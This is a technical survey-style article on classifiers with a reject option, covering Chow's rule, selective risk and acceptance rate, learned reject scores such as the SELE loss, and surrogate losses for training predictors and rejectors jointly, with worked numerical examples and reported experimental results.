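# Learned reject rules and partial rejection in classifiers: guarantees, calibration and evaluation

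## What it means for a classifier to reject

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed list of labels to an input, such as a letter to a scanned character or a crop to a pixel in a satellite image. Most classifiers answer on every input, even when the answer is little better than a guess. A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer, and the input then goes to a person, to a stronger model or back for more measurements. The idea is nearly as old as automatic pattern recognition. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of worn and badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory, and looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rate of rejection. Later names for the field include selective classification, selective prediction and abstention, while communication engineers speak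 of erasures.

A classifier with the classical reject option declines to predict when its confidence is below a fixed threshold. Later work extends this by learning the reject rule from data and by allowing partial rejection, where the classifier rules out some labels and returns the rest. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) lists both among the interesting developments in the field.

### Predictor, rejector and the two numbers that describe them

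A classifier with a reject option has two parts. The predictor, written h, assigns a label h(x) to an input x. The rejector decides whether anyone gets to see that label. In their survey Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe the rejector's task as finding the regions of the input space where the predictor is likely to be wrong. Let g(x) = 1 when the rejector lets the answer through and g(x) = 0 when it withholds it. (Some theorems also need values in between, which stand for a probability of acceptance.)

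How likely an answer is to be wrong depends on the posterior probability p(y | x), the true probability that input x has label y. If p(y | x) = 0.9, then nine in ten inputs identical to x have label y. The process that generates the data determines the posterior, and a model can only estimate it. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from errors in that estimate.

Two quantities summarise how such a classifier behaves, and the definitions in general use go back to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs that get an answer:

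acceptance rate = E[g(X)]

The selective risk is the average loss on those inputs alone:

selective risk = E[ℓ(Y, h(X)) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here E is the average over the distribution of inputs X and labels Y, and ℓ is the loss, usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong. Its acceptance rate is 80% and its selective risk is 40/800, or 5%. The share of all inputs that end in an error is 4%, which makes the classifier look better, so it matters which figure a paper reports.

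Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone. A classifier that rejects nearly everything can have a tiny selective risk, and one that rejects everything has an undefined selective risk because the formula divides by zero. Lowering selective risk generally means lowering coverage, and a reject rule sets the balance between them.

### Chow's rule

The simplest way to choose is to assign a loss to each outcome. A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of c, whatever the input. The aim is to minimize the average loss.

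Take a single input x. If the classifier answers with label y, it is wrong with probability 1 − p(y | x), so that is the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is the label with the largest posterior, and its expected cost is

r(x) = 1 − max p(y | x),

with the maximum taken over the labels y. This is the conditional risk of the best answer at x. Rejecting costs c. So the classifier should answer when r(x) is below c and reject when r(x) is above it, which is to say:

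reject x when max p(y | x) < 1 − c.

The average loss over all inputs is the average of the losses on individual inputs, and the decision on one input doesn't constrain the decision on another. Minimizing the loss on each input therefore minimizes the average loss. The resulting rule is Chow's rule, named after Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970.

When the largest posterior is exactly 1 − c, accepting and rejecting the input have the same expected loss, so either is optimal. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, accept such inputs, while Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, reject them.

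With K labels, the largest posterior is at least 1/K, so the classifier never rejects if the rejection cost c is above 1 − 1/K. For two labels, that limit is 0.5. Most papers keep c below 0.5 for any number of labels, which means the classifier should reject whenever its most likely label has less than an even chance of being right.

The value of c also limits how often the rule can reject. Every rejected input has a conditional risk of at least c, so a classifier that had to answer them all would err on at least a fraction c of them. Hellman and Raviv (1970) derived this bound for two labels in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, and the argument also holds for more than two. If the best classifier without a reject option errs on 6% of inputs, then at c = 0.3 Chow's rule rejects at most 6%/0.3 = 20% of them.

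It is not always easy to set a penalty for rejection, for example when a missed tumour must be weighed against ten minutes of a radiologist's time. One alternative is to fix the highest tolerable selective risk and accept as many inputs as possible; another is to fix the acceptance rate and minimise the selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both problems have solutions of the same form as the version with a set penalty: predict the label with the lowest expected loss, and reject when the conditional risk r(x) exceeds a threshold. The solutions differ only in the threshold and in how they treat inputs that fall exactly on it, which the classifier may have to accept at random with a set probability to meet its target. The result holds for any loss, with r(x) as the expected loss of the best label, so it also covers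 problems where some mistakes are worse than others.

### Three inputs

For example, a classifier has four possible labels for each of three inputs, A, B and C. The rejection cost is c = 0.3, so the threshold on the largest posterior is 0.7.

| Input | Posteriors of labels 1 to 4 | Conditional risk of the best answer | Chow's rule at c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.10 | accept, answer label 1 |
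| B | 0.48, 0.46, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.52 | reject |
| C | 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.72 | reject |

If the three inputs are equally frequent, Chow's rule has an average loss of (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30)/3, or about 0.23 per input. Answering on B as well raises the average loss to 0.31, and answering on all three raises it to 0.45. Rejecting all three gives an average loss of 0.30. Chow's rule accepts a third of the inputs at a selective risk of 10%. Accepting B as well doubles the acceptance rate but raises the selective risk to 31%.

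### Ambiguity and novelty

Chow's rule rejects B and C because their labels overlap. Inputs with the same features as B carry labels 1 and 2 about half the time each, and no classifier that uses only these features can do better. Rejecting inputs for this reason is called ambiguity rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues also use the term for errors that arise because a model is too simple for its task, such as one that draws a straight boundary between classes that a curve separates. The labels need not overlap in that case. More training data would not help in either case.

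In novelty rejection, the classifier instead rejects an input because it is unlike anything in the training data. A sensor may have broken, the population may have drifted, an adversary may have built the input to mislead, or the training set may have missed this kind of case, as every training set misses some. The model has then learned nothing about which label is correct for the input, so its output is extrapolation.

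A threshold on estimated posteriors detects novelty poorly. Common classifiers such as logistic regression and standard neural networks estimate p(y | x), the probability of each label at a given input, but not p(x), how common such inputs are. A digit recogniser's probabilities for a photograph of a bicycle must still sum to 1 over the ten digits, and a single digit can receive 0.95. Outlier detectors model p(x) but cannot detect whether labels overlap. A model of the joint distribution of inputs and labels could in principle support both kinds of rejection, but Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a model is hard to estimate when inputs have many features.

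Chow's derivation does not account for novel inputs, because it assumes that the posteriors are known everywhere, even at inputs that almost never occur. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) describes the classical rule as accounting for aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the labels, but not for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from knowing too little about the distribution.

Not knowing which function determines the labels can justify a rejection even where classes do not overlap and inputs are ordinary. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a noise-free setting in which some function from a known family determines every label. All posteriors are then 0 or 1, so Chow's rule with full knowledge would never reject anything. But a finite sample usually leaves several functions that fit it perfectly. Their strategy rejects exactly those inputs on which these functions disagree, without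 thresholding a confidence score. It never errs on the inputs it accepts, and they proved that no other error-free strategy accepts more.

### Two questions the classical rule leaves open

Nobody knows the true posteriors, so it is common to use estimates instead, sometimes without comment. For example, *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) presents Chow's rule as the optimal strategy but states it for the maximum predicted probability, while the proof of optimality covers only the maximum true posterior.

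Fumera and colleagues showed how a single rejection threshold can fail when a model's estimated posteriors are wrong. Suppose that, where two classes overlap, a model overestimates the posterior of class 1 and underestimates that of class 2. A single threshold then accepts some inputs as class 1 that it should reject, and rejects some that it should accept as class 2. Raising the threshold corrects the first error but worsens the second, whereas a separate threshold for each class can correct both. They tested this on 10,944 pixels from images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with five kinds of land cover and two classifiers, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network. Class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they set the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure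 accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds will fit a given set of pixels at least as well as one, given a good enough search. The argument about estimation errors doesn't depend on the experiment, but the size of the gain on new data is uncertain.

Good estimates of every posterior would be enough to apply Chow's rule, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues observed that the rule requires only the most probable label and whether that label's posterior is above or below 1 − c. For input A, estimates of 0.75 and 0.99 lead to the same action. An intermediate target is a score that ranks inputs by risk, and Franc and colleagues showed that a threshold rule requires only this ranking. One could also train a rejector directly, without scores, perhaps together with the predictor. A less demanding target ought to be easier to learn, but only experiments can settle whether it is in practice, and whether a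 learned rejector beats a plain threshold on the classifier's own confidence.

The other open question would remain even if the posteriors were known. Chow's rule treats B and C alike, although the posteriors give almost no information about the label of C, while for B the pair {1, 2} contains the true label with probability 0.94, which nearly rules out labels 3 and 4. A doctor choosing the next test would want to know that. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) illustrates this with simulated data in which class 2 overlaps with classes 1 and 3, but those two are well separated. A classifier with a plain reject option gives the same output for every doubtful input, whereas one that may return label sets can return {1, 2} or {2, 3}.

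*Classification Under Partial Reject Options* (Karlsson and Hössjer, 2022) presents a scheme that covers all these answers by having the classifier return a set of labels. A set with one label is an ordinary answer, and the set of all N labels is a full rejection. A set of 2 to N − 1 labels is a partial rejection, in which the classifier excludes some labels but does not choose among the others. The empty set means that no label fits. It guards against outliers, so the scheme also covers novelty.

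Chow's rule is the special case in which a correct single label gets a reward of 1, the full set gets 1 − c, and any other set gets nothing. The pair {1, 2} therefore gets no reward on B, however likely it is to contain the true label, so it is never the best choice. If small sets that contain the true label are also rewarded, a pair can be worth predicting, and the best set for each input depends on how much the reward falls with each extra label.

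### Two words with several meanings

In work on the reject option, "coverage" is the share of inputs that get an answer, but in conformal prediction, a family of methods that build label sets with a statistical guarantee, it is the probability that the set contains the true label. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) averages this probability over both the data used to build the set and the new input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds a stricter version that must hold for each true label separately. A classifier that returns all the labels on every input has 100% coverage in the conformal sense, because its sets always contain the true label, but zero coverage in the reject-option sense, because each of those sets is a full rejection. From here on, "acceptance rate" means the share of inputs answered, and "label coverage" means the probability that a set contains the true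 label.

"Calibration" on its own means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Some papers also call a training loss calibrated when minimising it leads to the best decisions under the loss one cares about; we call this a consistent loss. We use "held-out set" for labelled data kept out of training and used to set thresholds, which conformal papers call the calibration set.

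## Learning a reject score for a classifier already trained

A team often has to add a reject option to a classifier it cannot change, because a vendor supplied it or because retraining is too expensive. Franc and colleagues showed that the threshold rule survives in this case. For a fixed predictor h, good or bad, the best rejector compares a threshold with the conditional risk of h itself:

r(x) = Σ p(y | x) · ℓ(y, h(x)), summed over the labels y.

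With the usual loss, this is the probability that h is wrong on x. We don't know it exactly, so we have to learn a usable substitute from labelled examples.

### Three aims, one rule

The best rule is a threshold on r(x), with random acceptance at the threshold where needed, whether the operator sets a cost c per rejection, a limit λ on the selective risk or a required acceptance rate. With a set cost, each input can be decided separately, but the other two constraints apply to the accepted inputs as a whole, so the decision on one input depends on the others.

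To minimize selective risk at a required acceptance rate, a rule must accept inputs in order of increasing risk until it reaches that rate. Suppose a rule instead accepts some inputs with a risk of 0.30 and rejects an equal number with a risk of 0.10. Swapping them would lower the selective risk without changing the acceptance rate, so the rule is not optimal.

Under a risk limit λ, every accepted input adds equally to the acceptance rate, but its effect on whether the limit is met depends on r(x) − λ. Accepting inputs with risk below λ creates slack for accepting some with risk above it. The higher an input's risk is above λ, the more slack it uses, so accepting inputs in order of increasing risk again maximizes the acceptance rate.

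For example, suppose four equally common groups of inputs have conditional risks of 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and the limit on selective risk is 0.08.

| Conditional risk of the group | Risk minus the limit | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.06 | all |
| 0.10 | +0.02 | all |
| 0.20 | +0.12 | one third |
| 0.40 | +0.32 | none |

The safest group creates 0.06 of slack, and the group at 0.10 uses 0.02 of it. The remaining 0.04 is enough to accept a third of the group at 0.20, since accepting the whole group would use 0.12. The rule accepts (1 + 1 + 1/3)/4, or 58%, of all inputs, and its selective risk is exactly 0.08.

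The threshold in this example is 0.20, well above the limit of 0.08, because the limit applies to the average risk over accepted inputs and the threshold applies to the riskiest accepted input. An operator who confused the two and rejected every input with a risk above 0.08 would answer only 25% of inputs, at a selective risk of 0.02.

Requiring an acceptance rate of 58⅓% gives the same rule. A rejection cost of 0.20 also allows this rule, but at that cost accepting any fraction of the group with risk 0.20 is equally good, so the cost alone does not determine that the fraction is one third. Any cost between 0.10 and 0.20 gives an acceptance rate of 50%, and any cost between 0.20 and 0.40 gives 75%. The rule needs randomisation here because a quarter of all inputs have the same risk, 0.20. When the risk varies continuously, almost no inputs fall exactly on the threshold, so the rule does not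 need to randomise.

### A score that only has to rank

The rule uses r(x) only to put inputs in order. Franc and colleagues call a function s a proper uncertainty score for h if it preserves that order:

whenever r(x) < r(x′), also s(x) < s(x′).

For the four groups above, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 are proper, and so are −50, 0, 0.1 and 900. The numbers need not be probabilities or match any observed frequency. However, a proper score alone does not determine the threshold. With a rejection cost of 0.20, someone who knew r(x) could apply the rule at once, but someone with only a proper score must first use a held-out set to find which score corresponds to a risk of 0.20.

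If a classifier estimates posterior probabilities correctly, one minus the largest of them is a proper score. A support vector machine separates classes by a boundary without estimating probabilities, so it provides only an input's distance from that boundary. Some predictors output no measure of confidence.

### Regression on the losses

Both learning methods that Franc and colleagues propose treat the classifier as a black box. They use labelled examples held out from its training. The classifier predicts a label for each example, and comparing the prediction with the correct label gives a loss ℓᵢ, which is 0 or 1 in ordinary classification. The examples must be new because a classifier makes unusually few errors on its own training data. If it fits those data perfectly, every loss is zero and the methods can learn nothing about its errors.

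The simpler method fits a function s to the losses by least squares, minimising the average of (ℓᵢ − s(xᵢ))². Among inputs with a conditional risk of 0.20, a fifth have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The number that minimises the average squared error for these inputs is their mean loss, 0.20. With enough data and a flexible enough function, the regression therefore recovers r(x), which is more than the rule requires.

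### The SELE loss

The other method aims at the ranking directly. Its target is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all acceptance rates. Computing that area involves sorting the examples by score, which makes it awkward to minimise, so Franc and colleagues replace it with a sum over pairs that they call the SELE loss (for "selective classifier learning"):

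SELE = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓᵢ · [s(xᵢ) ≤ s(xⱼ)],

where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Each error counts once for every example whose score is at least as high. If a classifier makes one error on ten examples and that example has the highest score, the loss is 1/100. If it has the lowest score, so that the classifier's only error is also the answer it would give up last, the loss is 10/100.

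The bracket jumps between 0 and 1 and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The training algorithm therefore uses the smooth, convex function log(1 + exp(s(xⱼ) − s(xᵢ))) in its place. To see why this still produces the right order, take two inputs with risks r and r′ and scores s and s′. Their expected contribution is

r · log(1 + exp(s′ − s)) + r′ · log(1 + exp(s − s′)),

and it is smallest when s − s′ = log(r/r′). The score s(x) = log r(x), plus any constant, satisfies this for every pair at once, and it ranks inputs exactly as r(x) does. On this scale risks of 0.02 and 0.04 are as far apart as risks of 0.20 and 0.40, whereas squared error gives the gap between 0.02 and 0.04 little weight. That could help at low acceptance rates, where the rule has to separate safe inputs from very safe ones.

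When no two scores are equal, the area is at least as large as the SELE loss. It can be more than twice as large when the ranking is bad, although Franc and colleagues state that it cannot. For example, if the only error among ten predictions has the lowest score, the SELE loss is 0.10 and the area is 0.29. The factor of two holds if selective risk never falls as the acceptance rate rises. The method's consistency does not depend on this bound.

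Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, call the SELE loss a coarse lower bound and argue that the approximation is unnecessary. The area is quick to compute, since sorting n examples takes a number of steps proportional to n ln n, and it can serve as a training loss in which each example's weight depends on its rank. The argument is convincing when the classifier is being trained. With a fixed classifier, however, the losses are constants and the weights change only when two examples swap ranks. A small change in the score therefore usually leaves the area unchanged, so learning a score for a black-box classifier still needs a smooth substitute.

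### What consistency promises

Franc and colleagues proved that both methods are Fisher consistent, meaning that the function that minimises the expected training loss is a proper uncertainty score. The proof assumes that the distribution is known, that the family of candidate scores includes a proper one, and that the optimiser finds the exact minimum. The theorem gives no rate at which the score improves with data, and no bound on how poor the score can be when the family is too small. Franc and colleagues expected real data to violate all three assumptions, so they also tested the methods.

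### Results with simple classifiers

The experiments used logistic regression and linear support vector machines, trained on 11 classification datasets with between 6,435 and 581,012 examples. The learned scores were also linear. In most cases, 30% of the data went to training the classifier, 30% to training the score, 10% to tuning each of them and 20% to testing, over five random splits. A further 11 datasets had ordered labels, such as age bands, and the loss was the distance between the predicted and true labels. The table gives each score's average rank by area under the risk–coverage curve, where 1 is best.

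| Classifier | Its own confidence | Loss regression | SELE | Predicted true-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.73 | 3.55 | 1.36 | 2.36 |
| Support vector machine | 2.82 | 2.09 | 1.09 | not applicable |
| Support vector machine, ordered labels | 3.00 | 1.73 | 1.27 | not applicable |

The last column shows an earlier method that learns to predict the probability a classifier gives to the correct label, so it works only for classifiers that output probabilities.

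SELE ranked first in every row, and in each it beat the classifier's own confidence at the 10% significance level. With logistic regression, its lead over the true-class method was not significant, and the gains were moderate. On a letter-recognition task, the average selective risk fell from 7.43% to 6.42%. The plain probability was the best score on two of the 11 datasets, and on handwritten digits its risk was 0.69%, against 1.55% for SELE. Loss regression did worst with logistic regression, although it has the same consistency guarantee as SELE.

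The gains were larger for support vector machines (SVMs). On a forest-cover dataset, the SVM misclassified 27.4% of inputs. Ranking inputs by distance from the decision boundary gave an average selective risk of 25.7%, hardly better than rejecting at random. SELE reduced it to 17.8%.

Franc and colleagues also learned reject scores for a widely used program that locates 68 landmarks on a face but gives no measure of uncertainty. They used the score of a separate face detector as the baseline. Both learned scores beat it on 5,807 faces, and SELE did slightly better than regression. The baseline did worst at low acceptance rates, because some of the faces the detector scored highest had very badly placed landmarks. The SELE score had 2,448 parameters and was trained on only 3,484 faces, and it was still improving as the training set grew.

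A learned score helped most where the classifier's own output was not designed to estimate risk. But the comparison did not account for the possibility of using the score's training examples to train a better classifier instead.

### The price of a second training set

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024), an independent benchmark, shows how large that disadvantage can be. It compared 18 methods, all using neural networks, on 44 image and tabular datasets. For SELE and loss regression, it trained the classifier on half of the training data and the score on the other half. For softmax response, which rejects when the network's largest class probability is too low, it trained the classifier on all the training data.

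SELE and loss regression were the worst methods on tasks with more than two classes. The table shows their errors on accepted inputs as a fraction of the errors made by always guessing the most common class.

| Method | At 99% acceptance | At 70% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| Loss regression | 0.256 | 0.256 |

At 99% acceptance there is almost no rejection, so the gap in that column mostly reflects a weaker classifier. Rejecting by the SELE and loss regression scores also reduced error less. Going from 99% to 70% acceptance cut the relative error by 14% for SELE and not at all for loss regression, compared with 36% for softmax response. Differences between most of the 18 methods were not statistically significant, but SELE and loss regression were among those that did significantly worse than the leaders at some acceptance rates.

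These results do not contradict those of Franc and colleagues, who held the classifier fixed. A learned score may well help if the classifier cannot be retrained, because the extra examples then have no better use. If the classifier can be retrained and outputs reasonable probabilities, the benchmark results support using all the data to train it.

### A rejector for text with many right answers

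Some predictors have to stay fixed because the training data are not enough to score the alternatives. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2023) studies decontextualization, the task of rewriting a sentence from a passage so that it makes sense alone. A sentence has many correct rewrites, but the training data list only one or a few of them. Training the predictor and rejector together would require judging every candidate predictor's output on every training sentence, which isn't possible when a correct rewrite may be missing from the data.

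They therefore took a language model already trained for the task, kept it fixed, and labelled 2,000 of its outputs by hand as correct or wrong. About 11% of the outputs were wrong. Some took several minutes to judge, and the labels can't be reused for another model. They then fine-tuned a second language model as the rejector. It reads the passage and the rewrite and outputs a number r, and the system gives the rewrite when r is above 0.

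Accepting a wrong output costs 1 and rejecting any output costs c. Minimising this cost directly is computationally intractable, so training uses the surrogate loss

exp(α(r − a)/2) + c · exp(−βr),

where a is +1 for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one. The first term pushes r down and the second pushes it up. With α = 4, the value in the experiments, the downward term is about 55 times as large for a wrong output as for a correct one. The constant β is not free. It has to satisfy

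2βc/α = c · exp(α/2) + (1 − c) · exp(−α/2),

and the best possible r then crosses 0 exactly where the probability of a correct output is 1 − c, as in Chow's rule. The threshold is built in, so a different c requires a new rejector, whereas a proper uncertainty score serves every threshold.

Mohri and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee than Fisher consistency, one that also applies to approximate solutions. If the surrogate loss is within ε of its minimum, the rejection loss is within a constant times √ε of its own minimum. The theorem assumes that the rejector can be any function, which is only approximately true of a fine-tuned language model.

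At c = 0.07 the rejector lowered the error rate from 11.0% to 5.1% while accepting 90.6% of outputs. These figures imply that about two thirds of the rejected outputs were wrong. Even a perfect rejector could accept only 93.6% at an error rate of 5%, because after accepting every correct output it would have only wrong ones left to accept. A rejector trained with the standard cross-entropy loss accepted about 64.4% at a similar error rate.

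That last gap is surprisingly large. With unlimited data, cross-entropy training would recover the probability that an output is correct, which is all the rule needs, so consistency cannot explain the gap. The two losses may behave differently when there are few errors to learn from, and the rejectors learned from 1,500 outputs at a time, of which about 165 were wrong. The comparison was also uneven, because the cross-entropy rejector ranked outputs by the model's raw value for "yes" while the new method used the normalised probability. The result comes from a single task with a single predictor.

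### What is lost by fixing the predictor first

All these methods first train the predictor as if it had to answer every input, then add the rejector. This order does no harm when the predictor is the Bayes classifier, which gives the label with the lowest expected loss on every input. Its answers are already the best possible on any inputs the rejector accepts, and its answers on rejected inputs do not count.

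Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection*, asked when it is safe to train the predictor first and the rejector afterwards. They mainly studied regression, but they also proved a version for binary classification: if the family of candidate classifiers contains the Bayes classifier, that classifier is the best choice for any rejector.

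They also showed that, in the numerical case, the two-step method's average cost exceeds the best possible by at most the mean squared distance between the learned predictor and the ideal one, plus the average absolute error of the estimated conditional risk. The reasoning behind the second term also applies to classification. A wrong decision to accept or reject happens only when the rejection cost lies between the true risk and the estimate, so the added loss is at most the error of the estimate.

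When the predictor and rejector are trained together, the rejector learns to reject easy inputs if the predictor starts out badly on them. The loss on a rejected input is fixed, so the predictor gets no signal to improve on it, and training can get stuck at this poor solution. Li and colleagues proved that such solutions exist even when the predictor and rejector can be any functions.

Li and colleagues ran experiments on eight small regression datasets. A network trained on all the training data, with a rejector that averaged the losses of similar held-out examples, had the lowest average cost on every dataset at each of four rejection costs. Two-step variants with simpler rejectors often did worse than rejecting everything, so the flexible risk estimate accounted for much of the gain. Li and colleagues had adapted the competing methods from a setting with a cap on the rejection rate. Under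 such a cap, the results were mixed, and a network that learned the predictor and rejector together did best on some datasets.

Training the predictor first and then holding it fixed can make the final system much worse when the predictor's family is too small to contain the Bayes classifier. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a 35-point example adapted from earlier work on human–AI teams. The most accurate straight-line boundary classifies 24 points correctly, but to get 34 of the 35 final answers right, the system must pass 20 points to a person who is never wrong. Another straight line classifies only 21 points correctly but reaches the same total with 15 rejections, because it is inaccurate mainly in one region, which the person handles, and does better on the rest. A classifier that can draw a curved boundary does not have to trade accuracy in one region for accuracy in another,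 so the conflict between accuracy and rejection disappears.

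## Learning the classifier and the rejector together

A predictor trained to answer every input may be the wrong one for a system that answers only some of them. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri therefore proposed in *Learning with Rejection* (2016) that the predictor and the rejector be optimised together, each chosen from its own family of functions. Much of the later work on loss functions for rejection starts from their argument.

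### Why a threshold on confidence can fail

Suppose there are two labels, −1 and +1. The predictor computes a score h(x) and answers with its sign. A confidence-based rejector withholds the answer when |h(x)| is at most a threshold γ.

If p is the posterior probability of label +1, the ideal score h(x) is p − 0.5. The conditional risk is then 0.5 − |h(x)|, so a threshold on |h(x)| is Chow's rule. But training picks h from a limited family, such as the linear functions, which usually doesn't contain the ideal score. The best predictor in the family may put the boundary between the labels in the right place even though the size of its score is only weakly related to risk. In that case no threshold γ on |h(x)| separates risky inputs from safe ones. A rejector that is a separate function doesn't have to depend on the predictor's score, so it may still be able to separate them.

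Cortes and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional sketch. In a similar numerical example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the score be x − 0.5. The label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 between 0.5 and 0.9, and above 0.9 the two labels are equally likely. A rejection incurs a loss of c = 0.2.

| Reject rule | Share rejected | Errors, as a share of all inputs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
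| Answer everything | 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Reject when \|x − 0.5\| ≤ 0.1 | 20% | 5% | 0.09 |
| Reject when \|x − 0.5\| ≤ 0.4 | 80% | 5% | 0.21 |
| Reject everything | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Reject when x > 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 0.02 |

A threshold rejects a band of inputs around 0.5, where the predictor is never wrong, and the band reaches the noisy end only after it covers 80% of the inputs. The best threshold therefore rejects nothing and has a loss of 0.05, while a rejector that rejects only inputs above 0.9 has a loss of 0.02.

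Moving the predictor's boundary doesn't help. Any band that reaches past 0.9 leaves the inputs between 0.5 and 0.9 either rejected or labelled −1, which adds at least 0.08 to the loss, while rejecting the whole noisy end lowers it by only 0.03.

The example supports using a separate rejector but not training it jointly with the predictor. The predictor is the same in the first and last rows, so fitting a rejector to its errors afterwards, as Franc and colleagues do, could also find the cut at 0.9. Joint training helps only if the best predictor for the accepted inputs differs from the best predictor for all inputs, as in Li and colleagues' 35-point example.

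A model rich enough to represent the posterior needs no separate rejector. Here the posterior of +1 is 0 below 0.5, then 1, then 0.5 above 0.9. A model that learns these three steps has a largest posterior of 0.5 at the noisy end and 1 everywhere else, so Chow's threshold of 0.8 gives the loss of 0.02. The argument for a separate rejector therefore applies to linear and other small models, and how far it applies to a large neural network depends on how well the network estimates its posteriors. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, object that confidence-based methods may fail when the predictor isn't calibrated, which is common. This is true of a threshold fixed in advance at 1 − c, but a threshold tuned on a held-out set only requires that the confidence scores rank the inputs correctly.

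### The abstention loss

Let the rejector output a number q(x), with the system answering when q(x) is above 0. (The papers call this number r, which here already stands for the conditional risk.) The abstention loss on an example with label y is

1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[q(x) > 0] + c · 1[q(x) ≤ 0],

where h(x) now means the predicted label and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The costs are the same as in Chow's rule, but Chow assumed the posteriors were known, so he could minimise the average loss one input at a time. A learning algorithm has only a sample, from which it must choose h and q by adjusting the parameters of their families. As with the SELE loss, a small adjustment usually leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero and can't guide the search. Finding the best pair by other means is computationally hard for most families. Training therefore minimises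 a surrogate loss, and one has to show that a small surrogate loss leads to a small abstention loss.

### Two labels

Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, had already solved the problem for a single score f(x) that serves both purposes. Their surrogate depends on z = y · f(x), which is positive when the sign of the score is right:

- 1 − z · (1 − c)/c, if z is below 0
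- 1 − z, if z is between 0 and 1
- 0, if z is above 1

With c = 0.5 this is the ordinary hinge loss of support vector machines. A smaller c makes the slope for wrong answers steeper.

A score of 0 always has a loss of 1. A score of +1 has a loss of 0 if the label is +1 and 1/c if it is −1, so its expected loss is (1 − p)/c. It beats the score of 0 exactly when 1 − p is below c, which is Chow's condition for answering +1. Bartlett and Wegkamp proved that no other score does better, so the ideal score is −1, 0 or +1, with 0 meaning reject. They also showed that if the system rejects when |f(x)| ≤ 0.5 and the surrogate loss is within ε of its minimum, the abstention loss is within 2cε of its own minimum.

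For a separate predictor and rejector, Cortes and colleagues use the surrogate

max{ 1 + (q(x) − y · h(x))/2, c · (1 − q(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0 },

where h(x) is again a score. The first term is large when the rejector accepts an input that the predictor gets wrong, and the second is large when the rejector turns inputs away. At c = 0.2 the best outputs for an input that deserves the answer +1 are h = 2.6 and q = 0.6. The surrogate is then 0 if the label is +1 and 2.6 if it is −1. For an input that deserves rejection the best outputs are h = 0 and q = −0.96, and the surrogate is 0.52 whatever the label. These values are 2.6 times the true costs of 0, 1 and 0.2, so minimising the surrogate leads to the same decisions as minimising the abstention loss.

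If this surrogate loss is within ε of its minimum, the abstention loss is within ε/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)) of its own minimum. The multiplier on ε is about 2 at c = 0.2 and about 18 at c = 0.45, so the bound weakens as the cost of rejection approaches that of a random guess. *Boosting with Abstention*, by the same researchers (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri), also proves consistency for other convex two-label surrogates and presents a boosting algorithm that adds one simple predictor and one simple rejector per round.

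All these proofs allow h and q to be any functions. In that setting, a threshold on the posterior is already optimal, so this kind of consistency doesn't show that a separate rejector is worth having.

### Rejection as an extra label

With more than two labels, the simplest design adds "reject" as one more. The model has K + 1 scores for K labels, and the system rejects an input when the reject score is the highest. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed a surrogate for this design in the more general setting where rejected inputs go to a fallible expert. With a constant rejection cost it becomes

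−log s(y) − (1 − c) · log s(reject),

where the softmax function has turned the K + 1 scores into positive numbers s that sum to 1. Training thus treats every example as belonging to its own label with weight 1 and to the reject label with weight 1 − c. Each weight is the amount saved compared with a wrong answer.

For an input with posteriors p(y | x), the expected surrogate is smallest when s(y) = p(y | x)/(2 − c) and s(reject) = (1 − c)/(2 − c). The system then rejects the input when 1 − c exceeds the largest posterior, as Chow's rule requires. With c = 0.3 and posteriors of 0.48, 0.46, 0.04 and 0.02, the ideal outputs are 0.28, 0.27, 0.02 and 0.01 for the labels and 0.41 for rejection, so the system rejects. An input with a largest posterior of 0.90 gets 0.53 for its top label and is accepted. The label outputs must be multiplied by 2 − c to give posteriors.

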